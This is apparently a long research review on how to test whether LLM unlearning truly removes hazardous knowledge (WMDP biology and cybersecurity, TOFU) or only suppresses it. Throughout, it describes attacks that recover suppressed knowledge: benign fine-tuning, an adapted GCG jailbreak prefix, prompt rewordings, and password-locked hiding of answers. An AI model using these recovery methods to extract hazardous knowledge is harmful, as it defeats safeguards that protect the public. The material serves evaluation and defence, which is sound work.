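The case is harder when the key is held outside the model. Roger's essay prompted discussion of a model that "forgets" hazardous facts unless the prompt contains a password. Suppose one 128-bit password unlocked the answers to all 1,273 biology questions. If each option were equally likely to be correct, the answers would amount to 2,546 bits, and the weights would still carry at least 2,418 of them, because the password can supply at most 128. Almost nothing has been removed by the information standard, but by the security standard the answers may be safe from anyone without the password, since nobody can try 2^128 possibilities. A test based on fine-tuning would then wrongly suggest that the information was gone.

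The encryption example shows that a failed probe proves little about whether a model has lost information, though there is no evidence that RMU or its rivals encrypt anything. Li and colleagues relied on failed probes when they concluded that RMU did more than hide the information. Deeb and Roger observe that probes do poorly on RMU models even though attackers can still jailbreak those models.

A successful probe is more informative, provided it looks for the right thing. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained linear probes on models that had unlearned parts of two benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE (which contains news articles and Harry Potter text). For all the major unlearning methods, the probes could tell whether a text belonged to the forget set. The researchers then divided the information that the original model's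 activations carry about this into two parts:

original information = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge

Residual knowledge is the information about the forgotten data that remains in the unlearned model's activations. It correlated with the model's vulnerability to known attacks that reconstruct that data. A high estimate is a warning, but because the estimate is a lower bound, a low one does not show that the information is absent.

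However, these probes detect only whether a text was in the forget set. A probe might identify a text about an invented author even if the model no longer retains the author's birthday. Unlearning can even make these texts easier to detect, because it trains the model to treat them differently. Counting only what both models share should reduce that problem, but it still doesn't show that the model could answer questions about the text.

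### Facts that follow from other facts

Some facts cannot be removed on their own, because a model can deduce them from other facts it retains. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of an invented woman, Camila Flores, whose child is Wyatt Ross. If unlearning removes that fact but leaves the facts that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, the model can still deduce that Wyatt is her child. They count a fact as deeply unlearned only if it no longer follows from what the model retains.

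One test of unlearning consists of 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictitious people, with 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. It was used to evaluate four unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, on four models. The methods could remove a single target fact without much damage. When the fact also had to be impossible to deduce, they either left enough supporting facts for the deduction or destroyed more than 20% of the unrelated facts.

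Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, try to limit the damage by removing only some of the supporting facts. In their example, the fact to be forgotten is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which follows from their having the same parents. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.6 that he is Ginny's, 0.8 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.7 that she is Ginny's. The method treats confidence as the penalty for removing a fact and looks for the lowest total that blocks the inference through both parents. Removing the facts about Ginny's two parents does this with a penalty of 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3, compared with 3.0 for removing all four facts.

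In experiments on models of 27 and 31 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues found that removing only the target facts left them reliably inferable, and that cutting the inference routes to them produced deeper forgetting with less damage than removing every supporting fact. But the method cuts only the routes it has found, and even in the small example the model can no longer name Ginny's parents. The damage would presumably be greater in biology, where much of what supports a hazardous fact is ordinary science. If the answer to a WMDP question can be inferred from a virology textbook, a developer has to choose between leaving it inferable and damaging the model's knowledge of the textbook material.

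A user can also supply the missing fact. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, imagine a model that defines a tiger as a big, striped cat. Perfect unlearning deletes the concept of a tiger, but the model keeps "big" and "striped", which it needs to recognize zebras, and still knows what a cat is. If a user puts the definition in the prompt, the model can reason about tigers again. The researchers call this "ununlearning" and note that it works even on a model that never saw the forgotten data.

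In such a case re-teaching would raise the score, and the increase would show nothing about what the weights had held. Removal still has some value, because the attacker must first find the information and know which parts matter. But as with a search tool, a low score does not show how much the model could help someone who pastes in a relevant paper.

### Knowledge and capability

WMDP questions test knowledge, but the harm the benchmark is meant to help prevent comes from capability, the ability to carry out a task. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes knowledge, such as a particular fact or pattern, as typically localized. A capability arises when many pieces of knowledge, often from different fields, work together, so it is spread more widely through the weights.

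Barez and colleagues conclude that a model can lose the hazardous facts and still be hazardous. It might rebuild a security exploit from basic programming concepts, or find a different route to a chemical whose usual synthesis it has forgotten. No single piece of knowledge it used would look dangerous, so a forget set of dangerous documents would miss them all. They argue that this could happen but report no measurement of how often it does.

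The strength of the objection depends on how hard the missing knowledge is to rediscover. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* argues that skills also depend on information, since a model that has lost the syntax of Python cannot write Python. Roger expected virology to be very hard to rediscover from scratch, but thought that a model could probably work out known classes of software vulnerability given enough thinking time. He also expected rediscovery to become easier as models improve. The difference he draws between the subjects seems right, because many facts about pathogens come from experiments that reasoning cannot replace, whereas a flaw in a program follows from its code. A low score in biology, if it reflects removal, is therefore better evidence of safety than a low score in cybersecurity.

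Unlearning can also remove knowledge but leave a capability behind when the forget set taught the model something general. Yoon and colleagues describe a model trained without permission on another company's worked solutions to mathematical problems. After unlearning, the model might fail to reproduce any of those solutions and still be better at mathematics than if it had never been trained on them. By the retraining standard, that improvement should disappear too, but a test on the original problems would not show that it remained.

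### Reading the weights directly

Researchers mostly have to infer what a large model's weights hold from its behaviour. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, avoided this problem by using networks small enough to read directly. A typical network took 16 yes-or-no inputs and had to output yes if any of four rules held, each of which required four particular inputs to be yes. After training, each rule was visible in the first of the network's two layers as a group of large positive weights on its four inputs.

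The researchers erased one rule from the network in three ways. The first was gradient ascent. The second, the task-vector method, strengthened the rule in a copy of the network, then subtracted the resulting change from the original weights. The third was distillation, in which a student network learned to imitate the original on examples without the rule. The researchers tuned each method until the network never recognized the erased rule but still recognized the others.

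They then compared the rule's weights before and after, using cosine distance, which is 0 if two sets of weights point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. They also fine-tuned each network for up to 60 passes through the data and recorded when it recognized the erased rule at least 80% of the time.

| Method | Distance from the original rule | Passes to recover, training on the erased rule | Passes to recover, training only on other rules |
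|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 | 37, but 54% of runs never recovered |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 10 | 14, but 17% of runs never recovered |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 | No run recovered |

Gradient ascent and task vectors lowered recognition to zero but left the rule almost untouched. The networks could recover the rule from training on data that didn't include it. In the task-vector networks, on average between 91% and 100% of the weight change during recovery was in the direction that reversed the erasure, so random drift doesn't explain the rule's return. Only distillation removed the rule, by training a student network on data without it.

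The distilled networks also make recovery harder to use as a test. When Kodama and colleagues fine-tuned them on all the rules together, including the erased one, none relearned it within the limit. A network can therefore fail to recover knowledge even when it has the chance to relearn it. These networks, with two layers and a handful of logical rules, are far from language models, but they show that a network can score zero while its knowledge is intact.

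Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for the same thing in language models with three billion parameters. They estimated how much each neuron contributes to the right answer by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the answer's probability changes with that activation:

contribution = h × ∂P/∂h

A neuron with an activation of 2 and a rate of 0.05 contributes 2 × 0.05 = +0.1. If unlearning erases a fact, the positive contributions should shrink. If it masks the fact, the positive contributions can stay the same while other neurons develop negative contributions that cancel them.

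The researchers had the models unlearn facts about celebrities, such as which country a person comes from, and found mostly the second pattern. For most methods, negative contributions grew more than positive ones shrank. The researchers call the cancelling neurons "spurious unlearning neurons". They also checked whether the middle layers favoured the right answer over a wrong one. After unlearning with gradient difference, several layers favoured the right answer only about 20% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Reversing those layers' preference would have given the right answer about 80% of the time, so the layers still carried clear information about the facts.

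Their own method, SSIUU, adds a penalty on changes to the negative contributions, which forces training to reduce the positive ones. After SSIUU, the same readout gave about 50%. To test whether the knowledge was gone, they fine-tuned unlearned versions of Llama 3.2 on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested them on the rest. Accuracy rose from zero to 52.6% after RMU and 48.1% after gradient difference, but only to 14.8% after SSIUU.

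The last figure, 14.8%, may mean that many of the unlearned model's wrong answers hadn't changed. The questions had three options, and the test included only those that the unlearned model got wrong, so a model that guessed again at random would get a third of them right. The results for RMU and gradient difference are well above a third and suggest that knowledge returned. The contribution scores are only local estimates, since the rate of change may differ for larger changes in activation. Still, the results from two quite different kinds of network both show that unlearning can block the use of knowledge and leave most of it in place.

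### When suppression is enough

Whether that matters depends on what users can do with the model. If they can only send text to a hosted model, information in it is useful to them only if they can get the model to output it. *SoK* (2025), a survey that separates methods intended for removal from those intended for suppression, calls suppression the more pragmatic choice because full removal is hard to guarantee and may damage the model. Yoon and colleagues use the word "unlearning" strictly, but they agree that not answering is often sufficient when the aim is to control outputs. Deeb and Roger concede that safety does not strictly require removal.

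It is hard to show that suppression holds. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* says it holds against users who can only send text, but only "under standard conditions", and attackers look for unusual ones. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) found that unlearning methods performed poorly even against an attacker with no special tools who sends plain questions in various formats. Deeb and Roger add that developers have tended to overestimate how well their models resist jailbreaks. If the knowledge were removed, developers would not have to anticipate every prompt.

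Customers who can fine-tune a company's model have more ways to recover suppressed knowledge. They might even do so accidentally, since the small networks recovered an erased rule after unrelated training. The company can screen the training data or, as Li and colleagues suggested, apply unlearning again.

Once the weights are public, attackers can alter the layers that mask the knowledge, and they can keep trying for years with methods invented after the company ran its tests. Suppression that is adequate for a hosted model may then give very little protection.

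## Fine-tuning tests for knowledge that remains

An evaluator who has the weights can fine-tune the unlearned model, as an attacker would, and check whether its score rises. If the training text contains the answers to the test questions, a higher score may show only that the model has learned them again. If the text doesn't contain the answers, a higher score means they must have already been in the weights.

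The argument can be put in terms of mutual information. Write U(θ) for the unlearned weights, Y for the answers and T for the training text. Fine-tuning computes the new weights from U(θ) and T alone, so the new weights cannot carry more information about Y than those two carry together. If T adds nothing about Y to what the weights already hold, then

I(fine-tuned weights; Y) ≤ I(U(θ); Y)

A model that scores well after such fine-tuning therefore had the information beforehand. If the score stays low, the knowledge may be gone, or the evaluator may have chosen the wrong text for fine-tuning.

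### Independent facts

Deeb and Roger designed a test around this argument. They randomly divide the facts a model should forget into an accessible part, T, and a held-out part, V. The developer unlearns both parts, then an examiner fine-tunes the model on T and tests it on V. The facts must be independent, so that knowing everything in T doesn't help the model guess anything in V. For example, knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help it guess the year Juan Carlos became king of Spain.

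Training on T can still reveal remaining knowledge of V, because the developer unlearned the two together. If unlearning gave the model a general tendency to fail on such questions, reversing that tendency on T should also reverse it on V. By this standard, the best unlearning method is the one for which the most successful attack reaches the lowest average accuracy on V.

Earlier researchers often measured relearning time, the amount of training a model needs before it can again answer questions on the unlearned material. Deeb and Roger object that this measure has no baseline, because nobody knows how quickly a model that had really lost the facts would learn them. A fast recovery is therefore hard to interpret.

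The researchers used four datasets. The first contains questions about the years of major 20th-century events. The second sorts the MMLU subjects into ten categories with little in common, using four for T, one for V and five as material the model should keep. The third is a reduced version of WMDP. The fourth contains the birth years of invented people, which the researchers first had to teach the model.

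Deeb and Roger had to remove questions from WMDP because many of them overlap. Two ask about the same program file in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, for instance, so training on one would reveal the answer to the other. They also removed questions that test a skill, such as working out what a piece of code will output. They deliberately made the filter strict, and it kept only 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. They divided these into five parts of 157, four for training and one for testing.

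The main experiments applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model: gradient difference, RMU, and training on statements of the wrong answers. The researchers used plain sentences to unlearn the facts but multiple-choice questions to fine-tune and test the model, because they thought unlearning should remove a fact in every format. They capped the loss of accuracy on material the model was meant to keep at 5%.

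Gradient difference and RMU lowered the scores on the facts targeted for unlearning, and training on wrong answers lowered them less. Fine-tuning on T then restored accuracy on V to at least 88% of the original model's for the three datasets of facts the model had learned in its original training. It also restored most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had published. Stronger unlearning made little difference. On the historical dates, the researchers strengthened RMU until accuracy on the material to be kept had fallen to 25%, and fine-tuning still recovered the targeted dates.

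### Measuring how much came back

The 88% is a recovery rate, which Deeb and Roger define as

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after fine-tuning) / (accuracy on V of the original model after fine-tuning)

Fine-tuning the original model too is a sensible precaution, since practice with multiple-choice questions may help any model a little. But the formula doesn't correct for guessing. Suppose the original model scores 64% and the unlearned model has lost all the tested knowledge, so it still scores 25% after fine-tuning, as expected from guessing. Its recovery rate is 25/64, or 39%, although it has recovered no knowledge. If the original model scored only 45%, the recovery rate would be 56%.

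Subtracting the 25% chance level from both scores fixes this. With an original score of 64%, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model reached 56.3%, and the corrected rate is 31.3/39, or 80%. The reported rates are also slightly too high because Deeb and Roger kept the best of several scores in each test. In one of their controls, a model that had never seen the invented birthdays reached 31.2% by the same procedure, which gives an idea of the size of this effect. The margin of error was about 5.5 points. Even with any reasonable allowance for these effects, most of the knowledge came back.

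Another way to correct for guessing is to ask how much of the accuracy lost in unlearning returns:

share of the gap recovered = (after fine-tuning − unlearned) / (original − unlearned)

Łucki and colleagues published the figures needed to work this out for WMDP biology. They took unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B, which scored 64.4% before unlearning, and fine-tuned them on a few examples from either the retain set (general biology) or the forget set (papers on hazardous topics).

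| Unlearning method | Fine-tuning text | Unlearned score | Score after fine-tuning | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Ten retain-set examples | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| RMU | Five forget-set examples | 29.9% | 62.4% | 94% |
| NPO | Ten retain-set examples | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| NPO | Five forget-set examples | 29.5% | 47.4% | 51% |

For RMU with ten retain-set examples, the calculation is (61.6 − 29.9)/(64.4 − 29.9) = 31.7/34.5, or about 92%. The rise is roughly 400 more correct answers, which ten passages of general biology could not have supplied. The paper's main results table gives 62.4%, but that figure is slightly weaker evidence because papers from the forget set may contain some of the answers.

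Fine-tuning recovered less from the NPO model, which Łucki and colleagues read as "signs of deep unlearning". But their NPO model had also lost six points on MMLU, compared with one point for RMU, so some of the missing accuracy may reflect general damage. With 1,000 retain-set examples, the biology score recovered fully for both methods, as it did for a model they had only trained to refuse. A thousand examples could teach the model more than ten could, though the retain set is meant to exclude the hazardous material.

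### Facts taught for the test

On the invented birthdays, RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers were below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, the models treated with those two methods also scored below 35% after fine-tuning, not far from the 31.2% of the model that had never seen the birthdays. The two methods seem to have removed the birthdays, although they had only hidden the historical dates and WMDP facts.

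Unlike the other facts, the birthdays were taught to the model by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes to a model, which further training can easily reverse. They warn that tests using fine-tuned facts can overestimate how robust a method is. The warning applies to TOFU, because a model has to learn about its invented authors by fine-tuning before it can forget them. A method that makes a model permanently forget these authors may still only hide what the model learned about viruses from scientific papers.

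This conclusion depends on one dataset, and a fairly small correction reversed the earlier result. In an early version of the dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and fine-tuning did recover the information. After a reviewer's question, the researchers replaced the duplicates, and for two of the three methods most of the information no longer came back.

An experiment by Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, suggests that well-established facts return more easily partly because they occurred more often in the original training data. The researchers trained a model on lists of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, then applied unlearning until the model never produced the pair. Next they fine-tuned it on lists that broke off at "Anthony". The model began to write "Mark" again, although the new training text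 did not contain that name. After the longest fine-tuning, the success rate for recovering the pair was 100% when it had occurred seven times in the original data, 97% for five, 23% for three and zero for one.

Much of what a model knows about biology or software presumably resembles the pair that occurred seven times, since it appears in many documents and is connected to many other things the model knows. The experiment also shows how a fine-tuning test can miss knowledge that is still in the weights. Training on one item brings back another through the association between them, so an isolated fact might stay hidden.

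Deeb and Roger also checked whether the test would miss a model that hides each fact separately, since reversing the unlearning of one fact might then not expose the others. To make sure the model still held the forgotten birthdays, they stored them in the first half of its layers and let unlearning change only the second half. The model also had to keep other people's birthdays, so it could not simply fail every birthday question. After unlearning, it had 35% accuracy on the forgotten birthdays and 82% on the others. Fine-tuning on some of the forgotten birthdays then raised accuracy on the rest of them to 83%. The test can therefore detect fairly selective hiding, at least of the kind they created.

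### What kind of text brings knowledge back

Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned on general biology, which is harmless but close to the unlearned subject. Fine-tuning on harmless text that lacks the answers is called benign relearning, and researchers disagree about what makes it work.

Hu and colleagues at first emphasized the subject matter of the fine-tuning text. For WMDP, they picked 15 questions that a model had unlearned, found related public articles, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background, such as what influenza A is. They checked that the paragraphs did not directly answer any test question. After using gradient ascent to unlearn the knowledge from a model, they fine-tuned the model on these paragraphs and varied the text to see what mattered.

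| Fine-tuning text | WMDP accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 24.7% |
| Gibberish | 25.1% |
| General background in German | 43.8% |
| General background in English | 47.8% |

The gibberish result shows that not all further training undoes unlearning. The German result shows that recovery does not depend on the training text sharing English words with the test. Hu and colleagues checked on three other datasets whether the background text alone could teach a model that lacked the knowledge, and found that it taught nothing useful. They did not run this control on WMDP, so some of the increase here could come from the model learning from the text rather than recovering knowledge it still had.

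Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared subject in restoring forgotten knowledge. Earlier work with the BLUR benchmark had found that text closer to the forgotten topic restores more of it. But BLUR's sets of text differed in size, so a model received more training on some than on others, and BLUR measured recovery at only one point. When the researchers trained the model equally on every set and recorded the best result along the way, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much knowledge of Harry Potter as passages about Harry himself.

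They then separated subject from structure using TOFU. The model had to forget the full names of certain invented authors. Each test question gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name, in much the same words every time. One fine-tuning set asked other things about the same authors, such as where they were born. Another asked for full names in the same wording, but of different authors. The researchers measured similarity in wording as

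similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

This similarity score is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with nothing in common. The questions about different authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, and those about the same authors 0.23. After each of the three unlearning methods tested (gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB), fine-tuning on the questions about different authors restored more of the forgotten names. In one comparison after gradient ascent, it restored names within a few updates, while fine-tuning on the questions about the same authors restored none.

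The researchers suggest that unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock phrase that began the answers, "The full name of the author is", and had affected the names themselves less. When they supplied that phrase, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. Fine-tuning on other authors' names makes the phrase probable again, and the model then completes it with the name it was trained to forget.

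The case for structure is weaker for WMDP. There, Yoon and colleagues made a model forget a few paragraphs about an enzyme called ACE, then fine-tuned it on the same sentences with nonsense in place of the key facts. This restored almost all the forgotten information, and more than fine-tuning on questions modelled on the test did. But the test had only five questions, and the nonsense sentences still named the enzyme, so they shared part of their subject with the forgotten paragraphs. Structure also doesn't easily explain why Hu and colleagues recovered nearly as much with German text as with English. Subject and structure probably both contribute, in proportions that depend on what the model learned and how the developer made it forget.

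The dispute means that one fine-tuning run on one kind of text is a weak test. Deeb and Roger made recovery more likely by using the same question format for T and V. A developer who fine-tuned on loosely related essays might see no recovery and wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

Yoon and colleagues also used their explanation to improve unlearning. They had GPT-4o rewrite the forget-set questions in many forms, so that suppressing a single stock phrase would not be enough. After 50 steps of unlearning on the rewritten questions, fine-tuning on similarly worded text brought back none of the names, and supplying the opening phrase no longer worked. The model also kept more of what it knew about other authors. But these facts were again taught for the test, and Deeb and Roger found such facts easier to remove.

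### Correct letters and useful answers

A model may regain its multiple-choice score without being able to explain anything. To test this, Hu and colleagues removed the options from 70 WMDP questions and had GPT-4 grade the model's written answers from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92. Five unlearning methods that act on the model's output, including gradient ascent and NPO, lowered the average to between 1.06 and 2.19. Fine-tuning on the background text brought it back to between 4.97 and 6.20, so for these methods the written answers recovered too.

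Fine-tuning after RMU recovered 83% of the lost multiple-choice accuracy but only 9% of the drop in the grade for written answers. Accuracy was 51.8% in the original model, 30.9% after RMU and 48.1% after fine-tuning. The grade for written answers fell from 5.92 to 1.89 after RMU, then rose to 2.24 after fine-tuning. Most of the written answers consisted of a single repeated token.

When Hu and colleagues adapted the attack to the layer that RMU had altered, the grade for written answers rose to 4.84, although multiple-choice accuracy reached only 40.3%. The knowledge needed for written answers was evidently still in the model too, and ordinary fine-tuning had failed to bring it out, so the earlier low grade should not be read as protection.

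### When little comes back

Damage can also explain a score that stays low. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied 12 unlearning methods to four models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and measured what had changed inside them. For each weight, they computed how strongly the model's prediction loss on a kind of text depends on it:

Fᵢ = average of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

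L is the loss on a text and θᵢ is the weight. A large Fᵢ means that a small change in that weight would noticeably affect the model's predictions. The researchers measured the internal change caused by unlearning as the distance between the lists of F values before and after, as a percentage of the original list's magnitude. They computed it separately for hazardous text, text from neighbouring subjects, and ordinary Wikipedia articles.

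They also fine-tuned most of the unlearned models on 50 documents from the forget set. The table shows some results for Llama-3.1-8B, whose original scores were 69.8% in biology and 66.3% on MMLU.

| Method | Biology, unlearned | Biology, after fine-tuning | MMLU, unlearned | Internal change on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.3% | 0.24% |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9% | 68.7% | 60.4% | 0.50% |
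| Gradient difference | 24.7% | 27.2% | 24.2% | 11.40% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.9% | 15.26% |

Adaptive RMU and gradient ascent left the model with almost the same biology score, but fine-tuning closed 97% of the gap after Adaptive RMU and none of it after gradient ascent. The gradient-ascent model resisted fine-tuning because it no longer functioned. It had lost nearly all its general knowledge, and its internal workings had changed most on ordinary text. The biology scores alone are therefore not enough to conclude that gradient ascent removed the knowledge and Adaptive RMU hid it.

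The result for Zephyr-7B matches what Łucki and colleagues found. After RMU, the model scored 27.4% in biology and 25.5% in cybersecurity, both very close to chance. Fine-tuning raised the average of the two scores by 27.8 points, almost as much as RMU had lowered it.

The 50 documents came from the forget set, so they may have contained some answers, but they are very unlikely to have contained enough to explain a rise of more than 40 points on 1,273 biology questions. The collapsed models also gained almost nothing from the same documents, although they may be unable to learn much from any text. This experiment is best treated as support for the studies that kept the answers out of the training text.

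A model's score can also rise little after fine-tuning because unlearning barely lowered it. With the settings Ataee and Triantafillou used, RMU left Qwen3-32B at 83.0% in biology, slightly above its original score, and fine-tuning had almost no effect. So a small rise is informative only when the model scored low on WMDP before fine-tuning and still does well on general tests.

Internal measurements do not show whether knowledge is gone, because a method can greatly change how a model processes hazardous text without removing the facts. Across the 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B that the researchers fine-tuned, larger internal changes on hazardous text were associated with more recovery (a rank correlation of 0.65). A method's effects also varied between models. On the Llama models, RMU changed the processing of hazardous text more than the processing of text on neighbouring subjects, but on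 Zephyr-7B it changed the processing of neighbouring subjects at least as much.

### Fine-tuning and prompting

Fine-tuning results are usually thought to matter to the developer of a hosted model, even though most users can only write prompts, because fine-tuning sets an upper bound on what prompting can extract. A prompt can steer the model only through its input, while fine-tuning changes the weights and could in principle train the model to respond as if a helpful prompt were always present. The loss also guides fine-tuning towards a better result, whereas someone writing prompts has to find the right words among many possibilities.

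As Deeb and Roger point out, nobody can try every jailbreak. RMU resisted many automated attacks before people defeated it with prompts written by hand. If the knowledge does not come back even after an examiner trains the model on closely related facts, that is much stronger evidence than failed jailbreaks that no prompt will bring it back.

The scores from Łucki and colleagues fit this ordering. They adapted GCG, the automated jailbreak that had failed against RMU in the original WMDP paper, to work against unlearned models. A string of text placed before the questions raised RMU's biology score from 29.9% to 53.9% and NPO's from 29.5% to 46.0%. Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples had raised them more, to 61.6% and 52.7%. The attack also confirms that GCG's earlier failure was weak evidence that the knowledge was gone, since a prompt could still elicit it.

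The bound is a rule of thumb that can fail. If a model hid each fact in a different part of the network, Deeb and Roger expect that fine-tuning on some facts might not expose the rest, and a prompt aimed at one fact could then do better than fine-tuning. A prompt can also supply information that the model lacks. Their test doesn't cover general skills such as coding, because a skill is hard to divide into independent parts. The bound also depends on the best fine-tuning anyone has tried. If Hu and colleagues had stopped after their first attempt on RMU, they would have put the limit for written answers at 2.24 out of 10, less than half of what their next attempt achieved.

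## Rephrased questions and other answer formats

An evaluator who can only send prompts to a model can still check a low score by rephrasing the questions or reading the answers differently. As with fine-tuning, a higher score suggests that the model still had the knowledge, provided the new wording adds no facts. But a score can also rise because the model starts giving answers that the scoring software can read. Two studies of RMU seem to contradict each other largely because they treat unreadable answers differently.

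### Three ways to score one question

WMDP evaluations usually use forced-choice scoring, which takes the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer. Both *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) and *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) treat a low forced-choice score as a sign of successful unlearning.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, compare the most probable letter with two alternatives. The first is the most probable answer text. The software ignores the letters and computes how probable the model finds the wording of each option as a continuation of the question. Longer texts are less probable simply because they have more tokens, so the software averages over the m tokens of the option:

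text score = (1/m) · log P(option text | question)

The other alternative is free writing, in which the model writes its most probable response and the evaluator checks whether it matches the correct answer.

The three can give conflicting results on a single question. Suppose we ask an unlearned model the harmless question "What do bees collect to make honey?" and count each word as one token. The numbers are invented.

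| Option | Probability of the letter | Probability of the text | Text score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Pollen | 0.04 | 0.01 | −4.6 |
| B. Nectar from flowers (correct) | 0.09 | 0.0000001 | −5.4 |
| C. Tree sap | 0.03 | 0.0009 | −3.5 |
| D. Morning dew | 0.02 | 0.00001 | −5.8 |

The model correctly chooses B when scored by letter but wrongly chooses C when scored by text. Averaging matters here, since "Pollen" is the more probable text overall. The four letters together have a probability of only 0.18, so if a stray symbol has a probability of 0.5, the model writes that symbol when it is free to write, and gives no answer. Conversely, a model that always favoured the letter D would score about 25% by letter but might still write "nectar" when asked.

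An evaluator can test for a fixed preference of that kind by shuffling the options. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) tested ten questions about scientific findings, with the four options in all 24 orders. The original model got 227 of the 240 versions right (94.6%), and the unlearned model got 114 (47.5%). Accuracy fell wherever the correct option was placed, so a preference for one letter is unlikely to explain the loss. But ten questions are very few, and 47.5% is still well above chance.

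### A ten-fold increase, and from what

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested whether scores stay low after simple changes to the prompt. They applied two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU, to Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B. LLMU combines gradient ascent on the hazardous text with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on ordinary text.

Some of their prompts began with five solved multiple-choice questions from an MMLU subject, to encourage the model to answer. Others reworded the question itself, for example by translating it, turning it into a poem or replacing its technical terms with common words. The researchers reported the highest score that any of these changes produced, and wrote that such changes can raise accuracy more than tenfold.

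Only one of their models supports that figure. LLMU had lowered Llama 3's scores to 3.0% in biology and 1.0% in cybersecurity, and the best prompts raised them to 37.4% and 17.8%. Both starting scores were far below the 25% expected from guessing, and the cybersecurity score was still below 25% after rising almost eighteen-fold. The largest increase for RMU on WMDP was less than three-fold, from 6.0% to 16.4%, and no RMU model scored above 29.3%.

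A score as far below chance as 3% normally suggests knowledge only if the model answers the questions. Doshi and Stickland had the models write their answers and gave no credit for questions without a valid answer. They reported that LLMU on Llama 3 had 59.4% accuracy on the questions it answered. Dividing 3.0 by 59.4 shows that the model answered only about 5% of the biology questions.

Their way of choosing models made this more likely. For the models they trained themselves, they searched for a version that scored below 20% on the unlearning benchmark but above 50% on MMLU. A model that guessed at every question would score too high to meet the first condition, so the search favoured models that left many questions unanswered.

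### Malformed answers from RMU

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tried similar rewordings on the WMDP biology questions, with eight unlearning methods and three model families (Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3). They scored each question both by the token the model would write and by the most probable of the four letters.

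The RMU version of Zephyr-7B scored 14.3% when malformed answers counted as wrong, and 30.2% when the most probable of the four letters was taken as its answer to every question. Only 36.9% of its answers were valid, meaning that the token it would write was A, B, C or D, and 38.7% of those were right. On the questions with malformed answers, the most probable letter was right 25.2% of the time, no better than a guess.

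The same model, answering the same questions, scores 14.3% or 30.2% depending on how the software treats malformed answers. A rewording that gets the model to write a letter more often can double the lower score without restoring any knowledge. Across 19 reworded versions of the questions, the lower score ranged from 9.4% to 19.3%, while the higher score (by letter) stayed between 27.4% and 33.4%.

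For comparisons like this, Jang and colleagues gave each malformed answer 25% credit, the average score for a guess. The table applies their rule to Doshi and Stickland's biology results. "Before" is the score with the original wording, and "after" is the score with the highest-scoring prompt.

| Model | Score before → after | Valid answers before → after | Score with credit before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
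| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 14.6% → 29.3% | 37% → 91% | 30.3% → 31.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 18.5% → 25.4% | 27% → 76% | 36.8% → 31.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 10.8% → 21.3% | 36% → 70% | 26.7% → 28.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, LLMU | 3.0% → 37.4% | 5% → 77% | 26.7% → 43.2% |

With this credit, RMU's score rises by only one or two points instead of doubling, and LLMU's score on Zephyr-7B falls. LLMU on Llama 3 still gains more than 16 points, so the new prompt did recover knowledge in that case, though much less than "ten-fold" suggests. Doshi and Stickland picked the best prompt by the uncorrected score, so another prompt might have done better with the credit.

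Both studies can therefore be right about RMU. Doshi and Stickland showed that a simple prompt change gets more correct answers from the model, which matters to anyone using it. Jang and colleagues showed that the change adds little to what can be read from the answer letters, and they suspect that malformed answers explain many earlier reports of recovered knowledge.

ELM is a method that trains a model to respond to hazardous topics roughly as a novice would. About 90% of the ELM model's answers were valid, so malformed answers do not explain its score of about 30% on the original wording. One rewording raised the score to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. The rewording added no biology to the question, so it could not have taught the model the answers. The same change raised the ELM scores in all three model families.

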